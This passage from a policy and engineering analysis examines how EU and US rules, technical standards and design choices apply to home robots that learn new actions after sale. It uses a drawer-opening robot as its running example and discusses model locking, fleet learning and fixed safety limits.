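Before sale, the manufacturer must assess foreseeable hazards that could arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine with self-evolving behaviour. The recitals extend this to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. If the company planned for its robots to learn household chores from pooled data, opening drawers obviously belonged in the original assessment. If it only wanted the robots to get better at grasping, it could argue that it neither intended nor foresaw drawer opening. A company with vague plans therefore has more room to argue this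 than one that listed many ambitious goals. An authority might still reject the argument, because it is easy to foresee that a robot with a gripper will pull a handle in a kitchen.

The control system of a self-evolving machine that works with some autonomy must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule applies most directly to learned actions, and its effect depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. A robot that pulls a drawer breaks the rule if its defined task is "picking up objects from floors and tables", but not if the task is "helping around the house". With the broader definition, the manufacturer has to assess the hazards of everything it includes.

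Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, connects this rule to the concern that self-learned behaviour may go beyond the initial risk assessment, on which the safety certification depends. Mahler doubts the rule will be easy to apply, because users often decide what a robot does and where, and change their minds from one command to the next. A software update or a new robot hand may also require wider limits. The regulation leaves these problems to future technical standards.

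The regulation requires control systems to prevent changes to "settings or rules" that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them, and it expressly includes the machine's learning phase. If "settings or rules" means everything the robot has learned, on-device learning of physical skills would be close to illegal, because almost any change to how an arm moves could be hazardous in some situation. The wording makes more sense as a ban on learning that alters protective limits, such as the speed cap. One version of it appears in a clause about the limits of safety functions, and the provisions on intended evolution would have little purpose if machines could not evolve. But a second version lacks that context, so a strict authority could cite it to support the broader reading.

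For software that performs a safety function, a self-evolving machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must be kept for five years. Both records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine complies. Neither requirement clearly covers the policy that moves the arm. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but this need not include a copy of the old version.

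It must also be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. A robot that announced "I am closing the drawer now" would help an owner who still expects its old behaviour.

### Independent checks for safety functions that learn

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. But if a system that performs a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" through machine learning, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments in the EU. A safety function is one whose failure could increase the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot arm when it touches someone.

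The drawer-opening policy is not a safety function, so no notified body has to examine it. A learned detector that stops the arm when it recognises a hand would need an independent assessment. The pause for children described earlier is a safety function only if the manufacturer relies on it to reduce a risk. A manufacturer should not be able to leave the pause out of the notified body's work and then count on it in its own risk assessment.

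The European Union justifies the independent check of safety systems that learn by citing their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions is exempt. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to build protection from conventional sensors and fixed code, which avoids both the notified body's check and the danger that the protection itself will change. This seems a good incentive for home robots.

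The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines one design and the manufacturer keeps production consistent with it. In the second, the notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, and in the third it verifies each unit. Verifying 10,000 robots individually is unrealistic, and a single examined design may not represent robots that keep learning. Approving the quality system probably suits a learning product best, because the notified body can assess how the manufacturer handles changes as well as the version under review.

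When machinery has a learning safety system built in, only that system goes through the notified body's independent procedure, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), which collect the common guidance these bodies follow. The regulation likewise limits the category to "those systems". But the notified body's number then appears beside the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules, so a customer could easily think that someone independent had checked the whole robot.

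Certifying only one part can also miss hazards that arise from what the rest of the robot does. Suppose a notified body approves a hand detector because it reliably halts the arm. If the robot later learns to close drawers, halting the arm can keep fingers trapped, as described earlier. The detector still works as certified, but it no longer provides enough protection.

A certificate for an examined design lasts at most five years, counted from its date of issue according to the same guidance. A detector that adjusts itself every night could go through more than 1,800 versions in that time. The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about changes that may affect the design's conformity, so it would first have to decide which of the nightly adjustments might do so.

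The Commission could extend independent assessment to robots that learn new tasks. It can add a category of machinery to the list that requires such assessment if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one other condition, such as uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Injury data might not help much with home robots. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, reports that the Commission's study of machinery accidents concentrates on workplaces. Officials tried to add data from the European Injury Database, which covers accidents outside work, but the database's structure was incompatible.

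### Is the drawer action a "substantial modification"?

EU law does have an event that triggers a new assessment after sale. It is a *substantial modification*, and whoever carries one out takes on the manufacturer's duties and must perform a new conformity assessment. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The European Union defines such a modification by four conditions, all of which have to hold:

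- The change happens by physical or digital means after the machine goes on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Opening drawers creates new hazards, such as fingers trapped behind the drawer front. If the remedy is a sensor that monitors the gap and can make the arm back away, adding it would change the safety control system, so the protective-device condition would be met.

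The tipping chest of drawers is different because no guard on the robot would stop a child from climbing the drawers it left open. The wording on stability doesn't apply either, because it concerns the machine's stability, not the furniture's. If the only remedies are to anchor the chest or to stop the robot from opening drawers, the change may not count as substantial, however badly it could injure someone. The definition depends on what kind of protection a change requires, so it works best for hazards that engineers can deal with by adding hardware to the machine.

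Most of the difficulty comes from the words "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", which do not specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen or planned the change. Read literally, they mean that an update the manufacturer designs is never a substantial modification, even if the manufacturer first thought of it two years after the sale. The term would then mostly cover changes made by other people. The Commission's 2021 memorandum partly supports this reading, since it describes the problem as modification "without the manufacturer's agreement".

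The alternative is to judge a change by what the manufacturer had planned when it sold the machine. The recital on risk assessment refers to updates foreseen at that time. The European Commission reported in 2021 that some market surveillance authorities wanted a new assessment and CE marking for safety-relevant updates missing from the original risk assessment. This reading fits the purpose of the law better because it leaves no period in which a manufacturer can change a robot's hazards without assessing them before or after the sale. A company that wants to avoid a new assessment can still rely on the literal reading.

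How the robots came to open drawers makes a difference too:

| How the robots came to open drawers | Did the manufacturer foresee or plan it? | Who carried out the change? | Could it be a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers added the skill two years after sale | Yes, but perhaps not at the time of sale | The manufacturer | Only if plans made after sale don't count |
| Training on pooled data produced it unexpectedly | It planned the learning, but not the drawers | The manufacturer, by sending the update | Possibly |
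| One robot learned it at home | It planned the learning, but not the drawers | Nobody obvious | Unclear |
| Another company installed the skill | No | That company | Yes, if the protective-device condition holds |

The two rows about unexpected learning depend on whether a manufacturer that plans for a robot to learn has also planned for whatever it learns. If so, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by stating in the manual that the robot "may acquire new abilities". That would be strange, and the duty to assess intended evolution suggests otherwise, because a manufacturer can't assess an evolution it has described only as "new abilities". On-device learning adds another problem, because the duties fall on the "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a robot isn't a person in either sense.

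The EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, handles the question more clearly. The test is whether a change was foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and a change to the system's intended purpose also counts. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for that assessment. The US medical device regulator uses a similar idea in its predetermined change control plans. An undocumented drawer skill would not be exempt under such a rule.

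Even if a change is not a substantial modification, the manufacturer must keep a product series in conformity and take account of changes in design or characteristics. Suppose it has sold 10,000 robots and then installs the drawer-opening version in newly built ones. Robot 10,001 goes on the market with that version, so its risk assessment has to include drawers. The 10,000 earlier robots may receive the same software overnight without a new conformity assessment. The hazards in the older robots' kitchens are identical, so it would make little sense for the manufacturer to use the drawer assessment only for the new robots.

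### Does "self-evolving" include a locked model?

The independent check, the movement-space rule and the duty to assess evolution all depend on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. People disagree about whether it covers only machines that keep learning after sale or also models that a manufacturer trains beforehand and then locks.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) supports the broad reading. It argues that a locked neural network's behaviour still emerged from training and is hard to predict, so how the system acquired its behaviour matters, not when. On this view, a camera system that recognises people needs a notified body's assessment even if its parameters never change again. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business from the broad reading. But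 the argument has some force, because two of the reasons in the regulation's recitals, dependence on data and opacity, apply equally to locked models.

The narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", since a model that stays the same is not evolving. Mahler treats the phrase as a description of self-learning machines. The regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to evolution during its life, which does not sound like training in a laboratory before sale. The drafting history also hints at the narrow reading, because the Commission's 2021 memorandum referred to machinery "embedding AI systems" with a safety function, while the final law refers more specifically to self-evolving behaviour.

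The recital that excludes some software leaves it unclear whether a locked model is excluded. It describes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that follows a program for certain automated functions. A locked model can't learn after sale, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so it fits only the first part of the description. The text seems to support the narrow reading better, but the broad reading better addresses the risks that lawmakers said they were worried about.

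Both readings cover a safety function that changes itself on the device. For products that learn after sale, the choice between them matters when the learning happens through a fleet. Customers see the fleet's behaviour evolve, but to an engineer each robot carries a locked model that a company updates. Under a strict version of the narrow reading, the rule about task and movement space would not apply to the drawer robot if it learned only through the fleet. That would be odd, because a single update reaches so many homes.

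For safety functions, the two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Devices that detect people are on a separate list in the regulation, and their manufacturer can avoid using a notified body only by following EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard exists for a learned detector, the manufacturer needs a notified body's assessment under either reading.

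The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could help, although it told its expert group that the guide would be non-binding. In April 2026 the group agreed that the guide should focus mainly on AI and cybersecurity. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by a company that sells compliance software, follows the guide's progress. By 11 November 2026, the Commission had released four chapters with the group's endorsement, covering cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafters had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose a reading by 20 January without official guidance. A cautious company would use the broad reading for anything that protects people and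 record why.

### The Digital Omnibus moves machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

Until July 2026, a manufacturer of a robot with a learning safety function could expect to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it took effect on 27 July. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament promises "no overlapping rules" for machinery safety.

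The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but almost none of the Act applies to those covered by Section B, where the laws for each sector have to include the requirements instead. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. In return, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the law empowers it to adopt. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act. The omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the existing rules for self-evolving machines.

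The argument for the change is that two laws regulated the same thing in slightly different words. Mahler found such overlaps in 2024. Both laws required human oversight and data recording, but the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation required data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year. A single set of requirements written for machines could be easier to follow and to check. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising manufacturers' obligations without removing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

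*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objections to the move. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and leaves no record that would explain why. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that the move replaces clear duties with ones that nobody has written yet. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

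They are right that nobody can yet check whether the new requirements will be as strong. The interim arrangement also looks unreliable, because the omnibus cites delays in preparing AI Act standards as a reason to postpone other deadlines. The Machinery Regulation lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data and quality management, but it does have rules for machines that learn, so their claim that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far.

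The length of the gap also depends on whether machinery is compared with the original schedule or with the products that stayed in Section A. The AI Act's high-risk rules for machinery were due to apply in August 2027, but the omnibus postponed the rules for all such products to August 2028. If the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time, machinery will get its requirements on the same day as the Section A products. The postponement therefore delays protection by a year, and moving machinery to another section adds further delay only if the Commission is late.

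For devices that learn after sale, the requirements the Commission has to carry over matter more than the date. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not include the AI Act's article on conformity assessment, which exempts changes that a provider has determined in advance. Unless the Commission or lawmakers add a similar exemption, the Machinery Regulation will keep its phrase about changes the manufacturer did not plan, which gives no date.

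The new requirements won't cover every learned action either. Under the AI Act, a system in a machine is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or itself a product that the machinery rules cover, and the law must require an independent assessment. How the dispute about "self-evolving" is resolved will therefore partly determine the scope of these requirements too. Under the omnibus, a component performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems meant solely for automation or convenience don't qualify on that basis. A policy that opens drawers is for convenience. Its malfunction could still endanger someone, which can make it a safety component under another part of the definition, but it would not be high-risk unless the law required an independent assessment.

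The change removes the legal basis for one piece of the notified bodies' guidance. In a sheet approved in June 2025 and still in their May 2026 collection, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery explained how machinery bodies should check learning safety systems against the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The machinery bodies would have to meet some of that law's conditions on independence and competence, without becoming full AI Act notified bodies. The sheet relies on articles of the AI Act that no longer apply to machinery. A manufacturer whose notified body still cites it should ask which law the body is assessing against. The guidance on embedded systems and five-year certificates relies on the Machinery Regulation and still applies.

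### The United States and the robot standards

In the United States, a device that learns new actions often has no safety certificate to begin with. Most consumer products go on sale without approval from any regulator. Where a specific federal safety rule exists, the company certifies that its product complies, but there is no such rule for home robots in general. Children's products are the main exception. A laboratory that CPSC recognises must test them against the relevant rules, and must test them again after a material change in design, manufacturing or parts. These requirements cover what the company makes and sells next, so they are poorly suited to a toy that changes its own behaviour after it is sold.

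The AI strategy that CPSC staff issued in August 2026 covers the agency's own use of AI, for example to screen imports and analyse injury data. It contains no requirements for products that learn. CPSC staff asked in 2021 whether a product's next iteration is still safe after it learns, but there is therefore still no general procedure for answering that question before sale. A US manufacturer of the drawer robot doesn't have to decide whether an update is a substantial modification. It faces pressure mainly afterwards, through recalls and product liability. It can therefore improve a robot quickly, including to fix a hazard, but no one outside the company has to see the new action before it reaches customers.

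Technical standards could fill some of the space in both places. Manufacturers often follow them voluntarily, and shops or business customers may insist on them. The existing ones deal with learning after sale only indirectly:

- **ISO 13482**, in its 2014 edition, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard that the design has to control. This is useful for a robot that misjudges a drawer, but it is a requirement on the design and not a procedure for approving what the robot learns later.
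- **ISO 10218**, revised in 2025, is for industrial robots. The company that installs one assesses the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task. A new learned task would be a good reason to repeat that assessment, provided someone notices it. In a factory, an engineer probably would. A home has no equivalent person.
- **UL 3300** covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including models for consumers. It addresses dangers such as fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts. Those tests remain valuable after a robot learns, though a test of the arm's movements applies to the movements it could make that day.

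Work on humanoid robots has started with a different problem, which is falling. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safer in most cases, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone. In 2025, experts began developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A rule about falling will still matter if a humanoid learns to open drawers, since pulling a stuck one could upset its balance. But the rule would not by itself specify when the manufacturer should reassess the skill. UL 4600's note on continual revalidation, described earlier, comes closer.

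In the EU, a machine built to a recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use with the new regulation, and officials told the April meeting that they would restrict the presumption where a standard leaves out new requirements, such as those on AI safety. The drawer robot's manufacturer would then need its own evidence that the learned action is safe, even if the robot fully complied with an older robot standard.

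## Deciding what the device may change about itself

The drawer robot's manufacturer decides before the first sale which parts of its behaviour the robot may change, and that decision largely determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. It could freeze everything, or it could let each robot adjust its policy every night and use the new policy the next morning. The table compares those two designs with three in between.

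| Design | What it gains | What it risks | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully locked** | Every home has the version that the laboratory tested | Known faults stay, and the robot copes less well as its joints wear or the home changes | Tests of one version in many homes and on worn robots, and proof that the lock holds |
| **Locked, with user settings inside fixed bounds** | Owners can adjust things such as arm speed and permitted rooms | Two settings that are harmless separately may be dangerous together | Tests of combinations as well as single settings |
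| **Fleet learning with reviewed releases** | The manufacturer can fix faults and add skills, using rare events from thousands of homes | A fault that reviewers miss reaches every home | Tests of each release, including what the robot could already do |
| **On-device learning with approval before use** | Each robot can fit its own home | Whoever approves an action may not recognise the hazard, and every robot ends up different | Proof that approvers notice dangerous actions, and that the robot can't use an action before approval |
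| **On-device learning that takes effect at once** | The robot adapts quickly and nobody has to do anything | The first person to see a dangerous action may be standing next to it | Proof that nothing the robot could learn is dangerous, because there is no finished version to test |

The manufacturer can list every value of a user setting in advance, even though changing settings can feel to an owner like the device is learning. Six settings with three values each make 729 combinations, and engineers can test all of them in a simulator. On a real arm, they would probably test only the 64 combinations of each setting's lowest and highest values, and could miss a hazard in the middle of a range.

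How well approval before use prevents accidents depends on who approves. An owner who watches a clip of her robot opening a low drawer can decide whether she wants the drawer open, but she probably can't tell whether the chest will tip once three drawers are open. The manufacturer's staff would know more about tipping, but if each of the 10,000 robots proposed one new action a month and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 55 hours a day. That is full-time work for seven people with no weekends. The staff also couldn't test the policy they were reviewing, because it would exist only on one robot in somebody's kitchen.

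### Locking a model and checking the lock

A lock is meant to guarantee that the parameters in a customer's robot are the ones the manufacturer tested. Manufacturers usually do this with ordinary software security tools.

When engineers finish a version, they compute a hash of the model file. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if a single parameter changes. A common method produces a 64-character hash, even for a model with five billion parameters that takes up about 10 gigabytes. The manufacturer then signs the hash with a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Each time it starts, the robot recomputes the hash and keeps the arm switched off if the signature doesn't match it. The code that makes this check has to sit in memory that nobody can rewrite, since a faulty or malicious program could otherwise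 remove the check. Keeping the model file in read-only storage adds another barrier, because ordinary programs on the robot can't save a changed version there.

These tools leave some gaps. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the robot also needs a counter that stops it from loading anything older than a given release. The robot copies the parameters into working memory to run them, and a training program could change that copy without touching the file. The simplest remedy is to leave all training code out of the product. A signature proves only that the manufacturer released the file, so a policy that slams drawers could also have a valid one.

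Someone judging a manufacturer can check much of this without reading code. They can buy a robot from a shop and compare the hash of its model file with the one in the test report, then change one byte of the file and see whether the robot still starts. Comparing movements is a weaker check of the lock, because many current policies generate each movement from random noise, so the robot never moves in exactly the same way twice.

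### What can still change behind the lock

All of these methods protect a file, but a robot's behaviour depends on much more than one file. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot as a set of five components, a good checklist for anyone told that a model is "locked".

| Component | What it covers | How the drawer robot could change while its main model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Control of movement | Someone installs a small add-on module, or changes a number that the policy takes as input |
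| **Perception** | Interpreting images and estimating positions | An update to the hand detector makes it miss hands in gloves |
| **Memory** | Stored skills, past experience, and learned predictions of what will happen next | The robot saves "this drawer needs a hard pull" and applies it to every drawer |
| **Workflow** | Breaking a job into steps, and planning | New planning instructions put "open the drawer" before "carry the pan" |
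| **Body** | Calibration, and the state of sensors and motors | A wrong calibration puts the hand two centimetres from where the software places it |

Memory is the best-documented way for a device's behavior to change while its model stays fixed. The software agents described earlier became less safe through stored experience, although none of their parameters changed. Skill libraries are similar, because a robot that saves a sequence of movements under a name and can replay it later has learned an action, even though the hash of its model file is the same as on the day of sale.

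The components also affect one another. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot that adds a new task to its skill library may then need a different control policy to perform it. They also found that developers increasingly put changes made after sale into small, reversible modules and leave the main model's parameters unchanged. This helps safety in one way, because removing a module is easier than retraining a model. But a manufacturer that hashes only the main model would report "no change" even if a module had altered how the arm moves.

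The remedy is to sign everything that can affect movement and give it all a single version number, including modules, planning instructions, saved skills and configuration files. Some data, such as a map of the home or the calibration of a joint, has to differ between robots. The manufacturer can store that data separately, set a permitted range for each value, and make the robot reject any value outside its range.

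A simple experiment can reveal leaks that nobody thought of. The manufacturer takes back a robot that has spent six months in a home, then has it and a new robot with the same version number open the same drawer a few hundred times each. If the old robot pulls harder on average, something outside the lock has changed, and the engineers can look for it by resetting one component at a time.

### π*0.6: learning in rounds

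Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 learns from use with people still involved in the process. Its method, Recap, organises the coaching and practice described earlier into rounds. In each round, people label every attempt as a success or failure. The team then retrains the model that predicts progress and uses it to mark every recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. During training, the policy receives this mark as a line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", so it learns from bad actions as well as good ones. In use, the robot always receives the positive line.

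Physical Intelligence tested the method on laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%, without corrections from experts. Boxes took more work, with each round using 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert standing by. Output doubled after the second round but had fallen after the first, so a company that automatically released every new version would have sent customers one that produced less than the version it replaced.

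The most useful result for a manufacturer is that labels were enough to correct a known fault, without anyone demonstrating the task again. The robot had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a particular position. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

At each round, the team started again from the same original model and trained it on all the data so far, because this helped to avoid drift over many rounds. This is a good defence against the slow nightly creep described earlier. But the training marks every expert correction as a good action, whatever the progress model predicts, so if an expert in a hurry shoves a drawer shut, the policy learns to copy the shove. The reward also leaves out care, because it counts only success and the number of steps.

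π*0.6 also provides a neat example of a leak in the policy itself. Engineers can raise a number at run time that makes the policy lean more strongly towards actions marked as good. Physical Intelligence warn that high values can lead to aggressive behaviour, and they mostly controlled the effect through the training threshold instead. In a product, this number might sit in a configuration file, and changing it would alter how the arm moves without changing a single parameter.

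Of the five designs, π*0.6 fits fleet learning with reviewed releases. Each round produces a finished version that stays on the company's computers until someone releases it, so the company could review its safety first. The paper measures how well the robot does its tasks but doesn't describe such a review. Physical Intelligence expect demonstrations to keep defining new behaviours and practice to perfect them. If so, a person would usually have chosen the new action, but practice could still change how much force the robot uses.

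### Learning while Deploying: a new version between attempts

The system in *Learning while Deploying* removes the pause between rounds. Wang and colleagues first trained a policy on stored recordings, which included failures and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways for the task to go wrong. They then set 16 two-armed robots, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, to work on eight tasks. Four were kinds of grocery restocking. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, take three to five minutes each.

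Every robot uploaded its attempts to a central computer, which trained one shared policy on all of them and kept sending out new versions. Each robot switched to the latest version between attempts. When an operator took over to correct a robot, the correction also went into the training data. After four hours the fleet had collected about 60 hours of experience.

The scores below run from 0 to 1. In the long tasks, a robot earned half credit for a step it completed imperfectly or on a second try.

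| Training | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning on stored recordings | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus four hours of learning in use | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The robots also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with the policy that copied demonstrations.

These gains are large for an afternoon's work, but they don't show that a manufacturer has to skip review to get them. The version that learned in use had both faster updates and 60 more hours of data, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Wang and colleagues also tested their own adaptation of Recap, which scored 0.85, but it differs in its learning method too. Nobody has yet reported what the same system would score if it collected data for four hours, trained once and then waited for a reviewer.

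During those four hours, training changed only the part of the policy that generates movements, which has about 300 million parameters. The much larger part that interprets images and instructions stayed frozen. A salesperson could truthfully say that most of such a robot's model is locked, even though training had changed how the robot moves.

The system doesn't fit any of the five designs exactly. It learns centrally, as in a reviewed fleet, but changes take effect almost at once. The timing matters more to a person standing near the robot, so a manufacturer should judge the system by the standard for on-device learning that takes effect at once. That standard is hard to meet here because the method does not explicitly model the safety of the robot's actions, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Its reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. This was reasonable in an experiment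 with operators watching, but Wang and colleagues open their public account of the work with a robot that makes tea and cocktails in the reader's kitchen.

Turning the system into a reviewed fleet would be fairly easy. The central computer already produces every version, so the manufacturer would only have to hold each one back, test it and send it out weeks later. Adding review to robots that learn separately is much harder.

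### What makers of home robots say they do

Most home robots sold or tested in 2026 seem to follow the fleet design, although their makers write more about new abilities than about who checks those abilities.

1X plans to improve its NEO humanoid with data from customers' homes, which amounts to fleet learning. Owners can also book sessions in which a company expert remotely helps the robot learn a job it can't do. According to the company's FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can opt out of contributing their own data. But the quoted passage doesn't mention a way to refuse what NEO learned in other people's homes, or a review before new abilities arrive.

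Sunday, an American start-up, does more of its training before the robot reaches a customer. Its wheeled robot Memo learns basic movements from people doing housework in sensor gloves, then practises on the company's own test rigs, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). According to humanoid.guide, the company keeps training until the robot reaches a 99% success rate in its laboratory, and expects the skill to carry over to homes the robot has never seen. The risky trial and error therefore takes place on a test rig, with nobody's hands in the way.

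In the autumn, Sunday tested this approach in 20 homes. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo completed 121 folding sessions and handled 1,860 garments with no extra training for the new homes. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. This is impressive, but the percentage doesn't show how often people stepped in. If each session lasted an hour, the remaining 0.2% would be about 15 minutes, enough for five three-minute interventions. A few weeks in 20 homes is also too small a trial to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million uses, and it tested a task in which a poor result doesn't hurt anyone.

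It is less clear whether Memo will stay the same after sale. Bain Capital Ventures' *Robots, Finally at Home* says that every interaction of a deployed Memo becomes training data and steadily expands what the robot can do. This is an enthusiastic claim from an investor, not a technical specification, but it also points to fleet learning.

Sunday trained each of four copies of its model on a single demonstration of a different folding technique, then tested them on a garment that none had seen in that training. All four performed their new technique, though the company adds that one demonstration isn't enough for reliable work. Still, if one example can teach a robot a new movement, a manufacturer may soon want to let owners do the teaching. An owner who demonstrates how to close a drawer won't have assessed the risks of the robot doing it.

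Sunday has also proposed a reporting standard under which companies would state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. For safety, buyers would benefit even more from a fourth item stating which of the robot's five components can change after delivery and who approves the change.

None of these companies describes a robot that changes its own policy in a customer's home and acts on the change straight away. That may reflect technical difficulty as much as caution.

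### The arguments for and against locking

The case against locking a model is that the conditions around it keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues list four sources of change: the world, the robot's body, the knowledge it needs, and what people expect it to do. A robot that worked well in March may work badly in November because its owners have installed a new kitchen or one of its shoulder joints has stiffened. Locking could even create a hazard if a worn arm no longer follows the path the laboratory tested.

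However, most of this is an argument for updates, since the manufacturer can supply new knowledge and skills, and not for robots that retrain themselves. A new kitchen is a problem only if the model can't cope with unfamiliar rooms, and recent locked models cope with some of them. Broader training before release made a large difference for Figure's robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of their trials in rented homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

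Wear is the strongest reason for letting an individual robot adapt, because no two robots wear in the same way. But a robot can correct for wear by measuring its joints and adjusting a few numbers within a fixed range. It doesn't need to rewrite the policy that controls when it pulls a drawer.

Locking is hard to defend when the manufacturer knows about a fault, because a fully locked robot keeps that fault for life. At 200,000 drawer uses a day, a fault that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 73 times a year. A manufacturer that has promised never to change the model can only warn owners or recall the robots.

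Review also lets the old fault continue while people check the fix, and two weeks of review would allow about three more occurrences. But if the fix introduces a new fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, it will happen 20 times a day, which makes 40 occurrences if the manufacturer takes two days to notice. If the two faults are equally harmful, a two-week review is worth the delay as long as it catches such a mistake in more than about one of every 13 releases. If a fault is already injuring people every day, waiting two weeks would do too much harm, so the manufacturer should disable the skill while it works on a fix.

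The main argument for locking is that the manufacturer knows what is running in people's homes. If all 10,000 robots run the same version, a laboratory test is evidence about every one of them, an investigator can reproduce an accident, and the manufacturer can tell a frightened owner what her robot does. Fleet learning with reviewed releases keeps nearly all of these advantages because every robot stays locked between releases, but the manufacturer can no longer promise that the robot will be the same next year.

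### The choice for the drawer robot

The drawer robot's manufacturer should choose fleet learning with reviewed releases, and add a small number of user settings. Drawers are common enough that data from many homes will be valuable. They can also trap fingers, tip furniture and expose knives, so someone who knows about those hazards should review any new way of handling them. With either on-device design, that review would probably cost more than a company selling 10,000 robots would accept.

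For the five components, the choice could look like this:

- **Policy:** locked between releases, with no training code on the robot. The signature covers add-on modules and run-time numbers too.
- **Perception:** also locked between releases, including the detectors for hands and children.
- **Memory:** the robot may store facts, such as where a drawer is and whether the owner allows it to open that drawer. It may not save new movements or general rules like "pull harder".
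- **Workflow:** planning instructions change only with a release. Owners can choose rooms and times from a fixed list.
- **Body:** the robot may correct its calibration within a narrow range. Outside that range it stops using the arm and asks for a repair, and the technician resets the correction afterwards.

The reset keeps a repaired robot from applying extra force it no longer needs. Nguyen and colleagues observe that some forgetting is necessary when conditions change, and a repair is one such change.

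Some customers will be worse off. An owner whose drawer sticks may wait months for a software release that lets her robot open it, while a robot that learned on the spot might have managed within days. She can open the drawer herself in the meantime, and the manufacturer could reduce the annoyance by letting her report the problem with one tap. Engineers could also use those reports to decide what data to collect.

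Reviewed releases are also the safer choice if the company runs out of money. The robots would stay on the last tested version, with whatever faults it has, while robots that learned by themselves would keep changing after the engineers had left.

Another product could justify a different choice. A hotel with five robots and a trained technician might reasonably use on-device learning with approval, because the technician can stand beside the robot, try the new action on an empty drawer and reject it. The drawer robot's owners have no technician at home, so the manufacturer has to test and approve new actions before the update arrives.

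## Setting limits that hold whatever the device learns

The drawer robot's manufacturer plans to review every release, but reviewers will sometimes miss a dangerous movement. The robot therefore also needs limits that stay the same however its policy changes, and those limits have to sit outside the part that learns. If the robot moves slowly only because its policy was trained to, the next round of training can undo that. A separate circuit that limits the speed will still work after retraining because the policy can't access it.

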